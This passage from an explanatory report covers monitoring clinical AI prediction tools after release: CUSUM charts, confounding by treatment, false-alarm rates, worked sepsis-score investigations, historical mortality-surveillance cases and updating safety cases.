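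The monitor therefore tracks the chance of the outcome at each level of predicted risk. In this example, it would still find 10% in one group and 40% in the other. The researchers show that this works if either of two assumptions holds.

The first is conditional exchangeability. Among patients with the same prediction, treated and untreated patients must have had the same chance of the outcome if left untreated. This fails if doctors choose to treat the patients who look sickest. Analysts can also adjust for other recorded differences between patients, but not for a worrying appearance that nobody wrote down.

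The second assumption, time-constant selection bias, allows such a difference as long as it does not change. Suppose patients with a certain score would have a 40% risk if none were treated, but the ones doctors leave untreated have only a 30% risk. If the whole group's risk without treatment rises to 50% and the gap stays at 10 points, the untreated patients' risk rises to 40%, and the monitor can detect the change. If doctors also become better at spotting the sickest patients and the gap widens to 20 points, the untreated patients' risk stays at 30%, and the monitor misses the rise in the whole group's risk.

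The chart is a form of CUSUM. Analysts first use an initial group of patients to estimate how the outcome depends on the prediction. For each later untreated patient, the monitor compares the outcome with what this relationship predicts. In the version based on logistic regression, the chart's value is

C(t) = max over s of ‖ Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) zᵢ ‖, summed from patient *s* to patient *t*

Here *y* is 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 otherwise, *p* is the expected chance of the outcome, and *z* lists the factors in the model, such as the tool's prediction. The double bars stand for the overall size of the sum. Without *z*, a patient with an expected chance of 20% adds 0.8 to the sum if the outcome occurs and subtracts 0.2 if it does not. The monitor tries every possible starting point *s* because nobody knows when a change began. Analysts do not have to choose in advance the size of change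 to look for, as they do with the risk-adjusted chart used for the chest X-ray tools.

The software sets the alarm limit by repeatedly simulating outcomes for the same patients as if nothing had changed. It picks the limit that keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at a chosen level, such as 10%. The limit moves as the mix of patients changes. If only the second assumption holds, the monitor must measure changes in percentage points, not odds, because the constant gap cancels out only in percentage points.

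### Results of the method

In simulations, the false-alarm rate came close to the 10% target when the initial group was large enough, but exceeded it when the group was small. Three other results matter for hospitals:

- If the risk changed mainly among high-risk patients, strong trust in the tool substantially delayed the alarm, because staff had treated most of the patients who could have revealed the problem.
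- If doctors changed whom they treated at the same moment as the tool deteriorated, the chance of detecting the problem fell by 30%. The researchers designed this case to hide the change and consider it unlikely.
- Retraining delayed alarms. After a large change the median delay was 80 observations, while after a small one the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs, often because retraining had already corrected the tool.

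The researchers also used records of 2,434 surgical patients from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a tool to predict nausea and vomiting after an operation, and counted patients as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring started in December 2019. The chart began to rise in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. When the researchers instead retrained the tool every ten patients, using separate data for retraining and monitoring, they detected no change in calibration.

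The alarm is plausible, but it does not confirm that the method works in practice. The method is meant for tools whose predictions change treatment, and no clinician used this one. The researchers had also accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm. They suggest, as one possible cause, that the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. Such a change could itself break either assumption by altering which patients went untreated.

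### Comparing the remedies

Hospitals have several ways to separate a tool's accuracy from the effect of treatment.

| Remedy | Main assumption | Cost | Ethical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study only untreated patients | At the same predicted risk, they resemble treated patients or differ by a constant amount | Slow detection where staff treat nearly everyone | No change in care, but failures in high-risk patients may stay hidden |
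| Reweight untreated patients | The records include everything that influenced treatment, and some patients of every kind go untreated | A model of treatment decisions that analysts must keep up to date | No change in care, but a wrong model may give false reassurance |
| Use a baseline from before release | Patients, recording and other care have not changed | Low, but the baseline goes out of date | The hospital may keep a harmful tool or withdraw a useful one |
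| Run the tool silently | Care during the silent period resembles later care without alerts | A delay before release, or a pause afterwards | Every patient loses any benefit of the alerts during that time |
| Withhold some alerts at random | Withholding an alert has the same effect as having no tool | Software, supervision and enough patients | Some patients lose any benefit of the alerts |

Reweighting uses untreated patients to represent all patients. If doctors leave one in five patients with a certain score untreated, the analyst counts each untreated patient five times. But Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, note that hospitals often treat everyone above a fixed threshold, which leaves no untreated high-risk patients to count. They add that pausing an established service may require finding other work for its staff.

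Running a tool silently or withholding its alerts shows what happens to patients under ordinary care without the alerts. Because doctors still treat patients who worry them, neither method shows what would happen without any treatment. Ordinary care is the more useful comparison for a hospital deciding whether to keep the tool.

When a hospital changes the risk threshold for treatment, it can sometimes estimate the treatment's effect by comparing patients near the threshold, without randomly withholding treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) gives the example of a patient with a predicted risk of 12%, who would be treated while the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. This comparison provides little information about patients far from the threshold, who may be the ones the hospital most needs to know about.

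Developers can also build tools that predict the outcome separately for each treatment option. The monitor then compares the patient's outcome with the prediction for the treatment they received. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this approach, but note that it should ideally use data from randomised trials, and that without such data it depends on strong assumptions about unrecorded differences between patients.

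### The case for withholding alerts at random

By randomly withholding alerts for some flagged patients, a hospital can check both whether the predictions are still good and whether the alerts help. If 40% of the patients whose alerts are withheld deteriorate, compared with 20% of those whose alerts staff receive, the predictions are still good and the alerts are helping. If 20% deteriorate in both groups, the alerts are making no difference. Liley and colleagues add that a group of patients without scores provides clean data for retraining. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) offers ways to choose the size of this group and recommends planning updates before release.

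A large effect does not take many patients to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give a formula for the number needed in each group, where *a* and *b* are the two outcome rates:

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

N is about 40 for rates of 40% and 20%, and more than 1,100 for rates of 40% and 36%. These are minimums, since a study of either size would miss the difference about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 40% and 20%, the standard calculation gives about 80 patients in each group. Gower-Winter and Krempl tested their method on simulated effects and data from a fashion website, not in a hospital, and they did not allow for delayed outcomes.

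Newer methods can reduce the number of patients who must go without an intervention so that a model can be evaluated. Chen and colleagues tested whether Epic's readmission model predicted better than an older score, using a trial that randomly assigned 1,518 Michigan Medicine patients to receive a check-in phone call after discharge or no call. The standard analysis uses only patients who received no call, and it needed a trial of over 1,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in performance. The new method also uses patients who received calls, reweighting them to resemble a group without calls, and it needed about 200 people for the same chance. It depends on good estimates of each patient's risk and of the effect of a call, which may be harder to obtain elsewhere.

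### The case against withholding alerts

If the alerts work as well as in the example, withholding 80 of them would let about 16 more patients deteriorate. The hospital would be withholding warnings about patients who may be dying. The ethics board for the Michigan trial waived consent because the trial randomised an existing service as quality improvement, but missing a telephone call is less risky than missing a sepsis alert.

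If nurses have come to rely on alerts and check patients less often without them, withholding alerts may even leave patients worse off than if the tool had never existed. This would also bias the comparison, because the tool would appear to prevent harm that reliance on it had caused.

Randomising whole wards avoids this problem, because staff know whether they have the tool. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a trial that randomises caregivers in groups the best test of whether a tool is safe to use. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that it isolates the tool's effect, but warn that trials can take years and the tool may be out of date by the end. A single hospital may also have too few wards for a reliable answer.

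Randomising treatment can speed up monitoring or slow it down. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023), Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated a readmission tool and compared monitoring with and without random assignment of follow-up appointments. Random assignment sped up detection when the risk changed among patients who received an appointment, but slowed it when the risk changed among those who did not. A simple chart that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest method in some simulations and among the slowest in others.

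We think random withholding is justified while a hospital does not know whether an alert helps, provided that ordinary checks continue and an independent group can stop the study. Once good evidence shows that an alert prevents deaths, withholding it to measure accuracy is hard to defend. The best time for a comparison is therefore when the hospital introduces the tool. Most hospitals cannot train every ward at once, so they can draw lots to decide which wards start first and run the tool silently on the others until their turn. No patient loses an alert that the hospital was ready to provide, but the comparison ends when the last ward starts.

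## From a statistical alarm to a confirmed hazard

Any monitoring method will sometimes raise an alarm when nothing has changed. Suppose the imaginary hospital's monitor tests 40 indicators every week, such as the share of missing lactate results and the share of patients flagged on each ward. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hospital can expect about two false alarms a week, or 100 a year. If the indicators are independent, only 13% of weeks will pass without a false alarm.

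### Why most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often something really changes, as well as on the false-alarm rate, so a 5% false-alarm rate does not mean that 95% of alarms are real. Suppose 1% of tests concern a real change and the monitor catches 80% of these. The table shows 10,000 such tests, or nearly five years of monitoring.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
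| Real change | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No change | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, about 14%, are real, because hazards are rare. The sepsis score likewise has a low positive predictive value because sepsis is rare.

A stricter threshold makes alarms more trustworthy but slower. If the hospital cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per test, about 73% of alarms will be real, but the monitor will catch only about 27% of changes in the first week, instead of 80%. The monitor tests again each week, so it can still catch a lasting change later. The average wait for that alarm rises from just over one week to nearly four.

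Statisticians often describe a threshold by its average run length, the average number of tests between false alarms. With a 5% threshold, one indicator gives a false alarm every 20 weeks on average. With a 0.1% threshold, one indicator gives a false alarm every 1,000 weeks on average, but all 40 together give one every 25 weeks.

Repeatedly testing a growing set of data also produces false alarms. In *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004) examined 371 heart transplants at St George's Hospital in London. They calculated that an ordinary test at the 5% significance level, repeated after every operation, had a 17% chance of a false alarm at some point in the series.

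One of their CUSUM charts would run for 3,662 operations on average before a false alarm. They report that it would detect a rise in the death rate from 15% to 20% after 29 operations, but the 29 looks like a misprint. Such a rise adds one death in every 20 operations, and the chart signals only after more than nine excess deaths, so detection would take about 200 operations or more. St George's took at least seven years to do that many.

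### Corrections for many tests

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 40 tests, an indicator raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05/40, or 0.00125. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed. With this threshold, the hospital has a false alarm in about one week in 20, but it will miss many moderate changes.

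The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of a week's alarms that are false. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.00125, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The method raises an alarm for the largest p-value within its limit and for every smaller one. If the four smallest are 0.0004, 0.002, 0.0035 and 0.02, it raises three alarms and Bonferroni's method raises one. In weeks when nothing has changed, however, it gives a false alarm as often as Bonferroni's does.

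Neither correction removes the need for judgement, because indicators overlap. A broken laboratory feed could set off ten alarms at once, and the hospital should investigate them as one event.

### KAISEN: a monitor tested on planted changes

Simulations also let researchers count a monitor's false alarms and measure its delays. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) simulated patients for 16 prediction tasks, including sepsis. They ran each task three times, each time with different randomly generated patients, for a total of 48 runs.

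A CUSUM chart tracked the gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance. The researchers added one value to the chart for each window of 1,200 patients. From the 20th of 40 windows, they made the tool miss more cases in the Medicaid or uninsured group. They tried three alarm levels, each a multiple of the gap's standard deviation over the first eight windows.

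| Alarm level | Changes found, out of 48 | Mean delay when found | False alarms | Average windows between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 | 1.46 windows | 59 | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 | 2.50 windows | 27 | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 | 2.87 windows | 11 | 52 |

At the middle level, the mean delay was about 3,000 patients, excluding the eight changes that the monitor never found. In the imaginary hospital, 40 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis. If the score's sensitivity fell from 50% to 40%, the score would miss 12 more patients with sepsis during a delay of that length.

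All 27 false alarms at the middle level came from one of the three seeds, in only five of its 16 runs. Those five runs averaged nearly one alarm for every two windows before the change, while the other 43 runs had none. The overall average of one false alarm in 21 windows therefore does not describe any individual run. Seven of the eight missed changes came from a different seed. Its gap varied most at the start, so the rule set an alarm level too high to detect the change.

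Three seeds are too few to show how often this would happen, and the patients were artificial. But the results are a good reason not to copy a threshold from another hospital. Before relying on a monitor, a hospital can replay its own past data through it, first unchanged and then with a planted fault, to count the false alarms and measure how long the monitor takes to detect the fault.

### Testing for changed data and for worse accuracy

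In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should test separately for changed data and for worse accuracy. The first test compares data from before and after release. If they differ, a second test checks whether the tool's performance has dropped by more than the hospital can tolerate. A further step is to look for the patients most affected.

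The second test compares two hypotheses:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ and M₁ are the tool's performance before and after, and τ is the largest tolerable drop, which clinicians should choose for each use. The monitor raises an alarm only if the data give strong evidence against H₀. This prevents alarms about differences that are real but too small to matter.

The drawback is that the test can miss a decline larger than τ when samples are small. Suppose τ is five percentage points, and the sepsis score's positive predictive value falls from 20% to 10%, with 100 flagged patients in each period. The test does not raise an alarm, because a true drop of five points or less could plausibly produce this result. The test would need about 270 flagged patients in each period to raise an alarm for the same fall.

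The absence of an alarm cannot demonstrate that performance has held up, although Dolin and colleagues recommend this test for that purpose. A safety case needs the reverse test, which assumes that the drop is too large until the data show otherwise.

A hospital should also run the accuracy test on a fixed schedule, whatever the first test finds. Otherwise it will never test accuracy after a change that the first test misses. Both tests need confirmed outcomes if the link between inputs and outcomes may have changed, as with the circulating virus described earlier. Confirmed outcomes are scarce, so Dolin and colleagues suggest choosing the most informative patients for review, or using substitutes such as billing codes, which they acknowledge can become less reliable over time.

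Their paper is a position paper and does not test the whole procedure in a hospital. The statistical tests assume that patients within each period are independent. During an outbreak, patients on the same ward resemble one another, so the monitor would raise false alarms more often than the stated rate.

Dolin and colleagues also consider tools that retrain themselves, but object that these can adapt to random noise and that their failures are hard to trace because the tools keep changing.

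### Bristol, Shipman and England's mortality alarms

Two British scandals led statisticians to ask whether sequential tests, which update the evidence after each case, could have raised an alarm sooner. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, more babies than expected died after heart surgery in the 1980s and 1990s. Harold Shipman, a general practitioner (GP), murdered at least 215 patients before his arrest in 1998.

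*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied such a test to the Bristol and Shipman records. The test could have raised an alarm at Bristol after a 1991 national register of heart surgery was published. It could have raised one for Shipman in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data and the comparison group. The 1985 date is only theoretical, because death rates for individual GPs were not available.

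A study of 1,009 GPs shows how many of such a monitor's alarms can have innocent explanations. Twelve of the GPs, including Shipman, crossed the alarm limit between 1993 and 1999. According to *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004), deaths in care homes probably explained the other 11 alarms. Evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a public inquiry into the deaths of babies at an English hospital, indicates that Shipman's alarm would have come about 18 months before anyone raised concerns, but would not have revealed a murderer on its own.

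England has used CUSUM charts to monitor hospital deaths since 2007. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes monthly checks on 122 groups of diagnoses and operations. Soon after it began, the system helped trigger the first investigation into severe failings at Stafford Hospital, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*.

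Cecil and colleagues report that when the national regulator investigated alarms from this system, it found problems with the quality of care in 69% of cases. One in four hospital trusts said that the failings might have affected patients. The 69% is far higher than the figure of one GP in 12, but the two count different things. Reviewers who read any hospital's notes closely may find some poor care, so the 69% would be more informative beside a figure for hospitals without alarms.

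### Investigating an alarm step by step

In late March, the imaginary hospital's chart of flagged patients raises an alarm. Over the past four weeks, the sepsis score has flagged 320 of 4,000 patients (8%), compared with the usual 10%. If patients are flagged independently of one another, chance would produce a fall this large in fewer than one in 10,000 four-week periods. The safety team looks for a cause, starting with the explanations that are quickest to check.

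The first is the data feed. An analyst compares the hourly list of patients with the tool's log and finds that every patient had a score. The share of missing lactate results is normal. The analyst also compares the tool's inputs for 50 patients with the nurses' charts, and they match.

Next, the analyst checks the hospital's record of changes. The tool's software is the same as last summer, but at the end of February some wards received new thermometers, and the orthopaedic wards and the wards for older people began giving paracetamol every six hours instead of on request. Either change could lower the temperatures that reach the tool, because the new thermometers may read low and paracetamol reduces fever.

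If the tool had changed, the team could have run both versions on the same patients. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, describes this check on a tool that measures lung nodules on CT scans. The old and new versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change follow-up. This comparison shows that an update matters, but someone still has to find out which version is right.

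A doctor and a nurse then read the notes of 40 patients whom doctors treated for sepsis during the four weeks but the tool did not flag. The reviewers do not know which explanation the analyst favours, so they are less likely to look for evidence that supports it. They judge that 30 of the patients did have sepsis. Of these, 16 were taking regular paracetamol and never had a recorded temperature above 38°C. In a similar sample from a year earlier, this was true of only 4 of 29.

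Comparing wards separates the two possible causes.

| Wards | Patients in four weeks | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular paracetamol, new thermometers | 800 | 10% | 5% |
| Regular paracetamol, old thermometers | 800 | 10% | 5% |
| Paracetamol on request, new thermometers | 600 | 10% | 10% |
| Paracetamol on request, old thermometers | 1,800 | 10% | 10% |

The share of flagged patients fell only on wards where patients received regular paracetamol, regardless of which thermometers the nurses used. But something else may have changed on those wards at the same time, so the team needs to show how the drug could affect the score.

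The hospital stored the tool's inputs, so the analyst reruns the score for the 16 patients with their temperatures raised by 1°C. Eleven now pass the alert threshold. Nobody knows what their temperatures would have been without the drug, but the test shows that a 1°C reduction would have been enough to prevent an alert for those 11. A pharmacist confirms that the patients received the drug before the temperature readings.

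To estimate the harm, the team waits for the confirmed outcomes. The paracetamol wards had 64 sepsis cases in the four weeks, and the score flagged 19 of them. Before the change it flagged about half, which would have been 32, so 13 more patients went without a warning. In the notes, 5 of the 16 patients on paracetamol waited more than three hours for antibiotics. At that rate, about four of the 13 were treated late, although some of them might have waited as long even with a warning.

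False alerts on these wards fell even more sharply, from about 128 to 61, because many patients with a fever do not have sepsis. The positive predictive value therefore rose from 20% to 24%. Staff who monitored only this figure would have thought the tool had improved.

While the hospital works on a permanent solution, it keeps the new pain treatment because it helps patients, and keeps the score running because it still catches some cases. Every four hours, nurses on the affected wards now check patients on regular paracetamol for other signs of sepsis. The safety lead sets a date to review whether these checks are working.

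A hypothetical case in the Royal College's guidance ends with a similar compromise. A tool moves abnormal head scans to the top of a radiologist's list, but it is not designed for children. A child with bleeding in the brain waits several hours for a report. The department then keeps using the tool for adults and puts every child's head scan at the top of the list.

### What incident reports and overrides add

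In the Royal College's example, the radiographer sees the abnormality on the child's scan but does not mention it, assuming that the tool will flag the case. Counting scans or alerts would not reveal that assumption. An incident report can describe what people expected, what they saw and what happened next, so it can reveal a hazard that the hospital has no indicator for.

Staff file few reports because writing one takes time during a busy shift and because harm from a tool is hard to recognise. Some wards also encourage reporting more than others, so the tools in two wards may be failing equally often even if one ward sends six reports and the other sends one.

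Hospitals should use reports to learn what kinds of failure occur, but should not assume that fewer reports mean better safety. Networks that pool reports from many hospitals, such as the one run by the American safety organisation ECRI, can help with rare failures. A single report may be enough to start an investigation. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend a review after any report of serious harm or the return of a known failure, even if no chart has crossed its threshold.

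Override records are more plentiful because software can log each time a clinician rejects a tool's advice. They are more useful when clinicians pick a reason from a short list, since "patient already treated" and "reading looks wrong" call for different investigations.

The Royal College recommends tracking how often radiologists and the tool disagree. In its example, disagreement about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, which leads to a review of the cases and closer monitoring. Chance could easily explain this rise if each audit covered 100 cases (3 disagreements, then 8), but would be very unlikely to produce it if each covered 500 (15, then 40). Even then, the disagreement rate does not show whether the radiologist or the tool is right, so the College asks departments to check against pathology results or the patient's final outcome where possible.

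The guidance covers tools for medical imaging and cancer treatment, and makes several other requests of NHS departments:

- Name a person who is responsible for monitoring.
- Keep an inventory of tools, with the software version and installation dates.
- Monitor how people use the tool, whether it processes all the right images promptly, and how accurate it is.
- Report incidents to the hospital's own system and to the national Yellow Card scheme, whether or not the supplier is involved.
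- Check the tool again after changes to its software, the scanners or the image processing.

Departments choose their own sample sizes and thresholds according to the risk. This is sensible, since a tool that looks for collapsed lungs needs closer monitoring than one that reduces typing. But a department without a statistician may choose a threshold without knowing how many false alarms it will produce.

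### Seventeen radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic

*State of the AI* gives a rare account of what routine monitoring finds. The Mayo Clinic had released 17 of its own radiology algorithms, which together ran more than 10,000 times a week. Its team ran automatic checks for technical faults every day, charted use and failures every week, and reviewed each algorithm every year.

| What the team noticed | Cause | Response |
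|---|---|---|
| Weekly runs of an algorithm that maps nerve fibres in the brain fell to zero | A changed description on the MRI images meant that the software no longer sent them to the algorithm | Staff ran it on request until the team had updated the routing rules |
| Weekly runs of an algorithm that outlines the prostate fell to zero | Changes to the technical systems stopped images from reaching it | The team retired it, because another model was available |
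| Staff responses to body-composition results rose sharply | A new user who wanted kidney-stone results was responding to the wrong ones | The team explained the mistake and improved its training materials |
| An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more and more often | It could not process large images with thin slices | The team stopped sending it such images and began developing a new model |

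The artery algorithm's failures took longest to understand. When it failed, specialists had to outline the arteries themselves, which raised the median turnaround time from 19 to 44 minutes. They reported many of the failures, but each case looked different. The team found the pattern only when it examined the cases together in the 2024 annual review.

Most failures involved a new type of CT scanner, but the algorithm worked on some of that scanner's images, so the scanner alone did not explain the failures. By comparing successful and failed runs, the team traced the problem to images larger than 512 by 512 pixels and slices thinner than 0.5 mm. It could then exclude those images without excluding every scan from the new machines. This also saved time, because the algorithm often spent more than an hour on a large image before failing.

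The Mayo team found all four problems by counting runs, failures or staff responses, without using confirmed outcomes. Before it began regular monitoring, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing. Simple counts are therefore a good place for a hospital to start. They would not reveal an algorithm that ran normally but outlined the wrong part of the body, so the team still relies on staff to report such errors. For three algorithms, it also keeps the outlines that specialists have corrected.

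The account does not give the number of false alarms, so other hospitals cannot use it to estimate how much staff time they would spend per real problem found.

### Acting before there is proof

St George's stopped its heart transplants in 2000 after a run of deaths. Newspapers reported that eight of the last ten patients had died, although Poloniecki and colleagues counted five deaths within 30 days. Over the whole programme, 79 of 371 patients (21%) had died within 30 days, compared with the benchmark of 15%.

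The researchers applied seven statistical tests. At the end of the series, three indicated too many deaths and four did not, so the hospital had to decide without a clear statistical answer. Nobody could calculate the chance of a false alarm, because people had only decided to test after seeing the deaths. The benchmark was also uncertain, since published estimates of the national death rate ranged from 9% to about 12%.

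One reason to act early is that harm continues while investigators look for proof. In the KAISEN simulation, the failing tool was used on thousands of patients, on average, before an alarm, and an investigation adds more time. Some precautions, such as asking nurses to make an extra check for two weeks, also waste little effort if the alarm turns out to be false.

Waiting can be justified because most alarms may be false and some precautions cause harm. If the imaginary hospital switches off a sepsis score that still works, 20 patients in every 1,000 will lose a correct alert. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that switching off software that blocks unsafe outputs or identifies urgent cases can also cause harm, and advise checking first that the fallback works. Staff also learn to ignore the monitor after repeated false alarms. Poloniecki and colleagues warn that stopping a service damages confidence,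 which a later inquiry may not be able to restore.

A simple calculation helps to compare these risks. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *B* the harm that a precaution would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the precaution. The hospital should act if

p × B > C

When *p* is 14%, as in the first example, a precaution is worthwhile if it would prevent about seven times as much harm as it causes. An extra check for sepsis easily meets this condition, but switching off the score probably does not. As the investigation rules out innocent explanations, *p* rises and stronger action becomes reasonable.

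| Action | Main cost if the alarm is false | Reasonable when |
|---|---|---|
| Warn staff and add manual checks | Staff time | The alarm is still unexplained after a check of the data feed |
| Stop using the tool for one group of patients | That group loses correct alerts | Case notes or comparisons between wards point to that group |
| Return to the previous software version | The hospital loses other improvements | The new version does worse on the same patients |
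| Switch the tool off everywhere | All patients lose correct alerts | Serious harm is likely and staff can manage safely without it |

These conditions apply to alarms whose possible harm is moderate. If a dosing tool recommends ten times the safe dose, the hospital should stop using it at once and investigate afterwards, because *B* is so large that even a small *p* justifies the interruption. The hospital can often keep running the tool without showing its output to clinicians, to continue collecting evidence.

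The hospital should write down these rules before the tool goes live and name someone who can apply them at night and at weekends. If it waits until after a run of deaths, people will disagree about which test to trust, as they could have at St George's, and each side will be able to find a test that supports its view.

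## Revising the safety case with new evidence

After investigating the paracetamol alarm, the imaginary hospital knows that its sepsis score misses more cases on wards where patients take the drug regularly. But its safety case still includes the claim that the hospital controls the risk of missing alerts, based on a test on records from before the change in pain treatment. Someone now has to find and rewrite every part of the case that the discovery affects. How hard this is depends on what people wrote down before release.

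### A hazard log before release: MiADE

Jennifer Jiang-Kells and other researchers at University College London Hospitals developed MiADE, a tool that reads a doctor's note and suggests diagnosis codes for the patient's record. The doctor accepts or rejects each suggestion. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* (Jiang-Kells, Brandreth and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops the team held, where clinicians, data specialists and software engineers discussed what could go wrong. The resulting hazard log had three groups of risks. In the right-hand column below, we suggest how to detect each of them after release.

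| Risk in the hazard log | Example | Routine data that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| MiADE fails | The software crashes or leaks data | Error logs, and notes sent to MiADE that get no reply |
| MiADE disturbs the record system | It exposes a bug in a function that nobody had used before | Differences between the codes doctors accept and those the system saves |
| Clinicians change their behaviour | A doctor accepts suggestions without checking them properly | A sample of accepted codes, compared with the notes |

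In a test on 50 discharge summaries, MiADE looked for diagnoses in ordinary prose. It made 122 suggestions, of which 79 (65%) were correct, and missed 26 diagnoses. The team therefore restricted the live version to sections with headings such as "Diagnoses". Jiang-Kells and colleagues think wrong suggestions are unlikely to cause harm because doctors must review them. The safety argument relies heavily on these reviews, but the hazard log includes the risk that doctors will not check suggestions properly.

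The hospital's clinical safety committee received the safety case, and a trial of MiADE for up to 100 users began in February 2024. By 8 May, MiADE had processed 1,645 documents and doctors had added 317 of its suggestions to 111 patients' records. A reviewer could compare all 317 with the original notes in a few days to show the hospital how often doctors accept a wrong suggestion.

### Dynamic safety cases

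Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed a way to keep a safety case up to date in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), using an example from aviation. In slides based on that paper, Habli, in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, gives four principles:

- Continuity: safety depends on how people operate a system, so they must keep assessing it while it is in use.
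- Proactivity: they should look for early signs of danger as well as faults and failures.
- Computability: they should be able to calculate their current confidence in a claim from operational data. Habli leaves open how much automation this needs.
- Updatability: the argument has a clear structure but also a list of open tasks, because the system is still changing.

Revising the safety case follows a cycle of identifying, monitoring, analysing and responding. People first identify an assurance deficit, which is a gap in knowledge that weakens a claim, and choose a measurement that would reveal a problem. For the sepsis score, they might not know whether blood results always reach the tool in time, so they would measure the delay. The hospital then monitors the delay, analyses what it means for the claim, and responds by changing the ward's routine, the safety case or both.

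Some responses can follow rules written in advance. In one of Habli's examples, if air traffic becomes denser than the safety case assumes, software removes the parts of the argument that depend on that assumption. In another, if confidence in a claim falls below a set level, software assigns an engineer an urgent task to inspect the evidence.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator links a measurement to a particular part of the safety case. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* builds indicators from four components, shown here with examples from aircraft taxiing and the imaginary hospital.

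| Component | Aircraft taxiing | Sepsis score |
|---|---|---|
| Measure: something people can observe directly | The aircraft's position on the runway | When staff took a blood sample, and when the result reached the tool |
| Metric: a figure calculated from measures | How often an aircraft runs off the side | Share of results that arrive within an hour |
| Threshold: the limit for the metric | No more than once | At least 90% |
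| Exposure: the period or number of events covered | A million taxi operations | The latest 100 samples on each ward |

Indicators should track whether staff still follow safety controls, as well as whether harm occurs. Staff may relax a control to save time, see no ill effects and then relax another, so the risk may rise while the number of accidents stays at zero. Aviation specialists call this gradual relaxation "practical drift", which is different from drift in a tool's data.

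The UL 4600 standard uses safety performance indicators for autonomous vehicles. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) treats a breach of an indicator as refuting the safety claim linked to it. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) instead uses operational data to raise or lower confidence in the claim. Adjusting confidence gradually suits hospitals better because a single breach may be due to chance or a recording error.

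### Tracing what a change affects

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, explain that a challenge to a safety case can come from a new requirement, from experience that contradicts the evidence, or from a change in context. Changes in context are easy to miss. For example, train drivers may hear a warning buzzer so often that they cancel it without thinking. The buzzer still works, but the safety case's assumption that drivers respond to it no longer holds.

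Kelly and McDermid divide the update into two phases. In the damage phase, the team marks the challenged item and follows its links to every claim that relies on it, then to the claims above those. In the recovery phase, the team chooses a remedy and checks whether it damages anything else. The team may have to alternate between the two phases several times.

Software can help find the parts of a safety case that a system change affects. Ankit, Khoshmanesh and colleagues (2019) developed a method for this in *Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases*. A claim linked to the change may still be true. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, notes that an argument may be strong enough to survive a challenge, in which case the team should record why.

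### A worked update: late lactate results

The imaginary hospital's safety case assumes that lactate results reach the sepsis score within an hour of sampling. In October, 94% of results across the hospital (940 of 1,000) arrive in time, which is above the 90% threshold, but only 68 of 100 do on the respiratory ward. The indicator applies to each ward separately because the hospital-wide figure can hide delays on a single ward.

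Most delays happen at night, when only 12 of 40 results arrive in time, compared with 56 of 60 during the day. The safety team visits the ward and learns that it moved to another building in September. The new building has no tube system for sending samples to the laboratory, and at night a porter collects them every three hours.

The tool treats a missing lactate result as normal, so a delay can lower a patient's score. An analyst reruns the score for the 28 night-time results that arrived late, as if each had arrived after an hour. In five cases the alert would have come at least an hour sooner. A doctor reads the notes and judges that two of the five patients had sepsis. Two cases are too few to estimate how often patients are harmed, but they show that late results can delay alerts for patients with sepsis.

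The team then traces the one-hour assumption through the safety case.

| Part of the safety case | Link to the assumption | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test on last year's records | Analysts gave the tool each result one hour after sampling | No longer counts as evidence for the respiratory ward at night |
| Trial month on two wards | Both wards are near the laboratory | Still counts for those wards |
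| Logs of how quickly alerts reached a nurse | None, because the clock starts when the tool sends the alert | Still accurate, but cannot show that the alert itself was late |
| Claims that the hospital controls missing and late alerts | Both rely on the test | Unsupported for this ward at night |
| Claim that the tool is safe enough on adult wards | Relies on both of those claims | Needs an exception or a new control |

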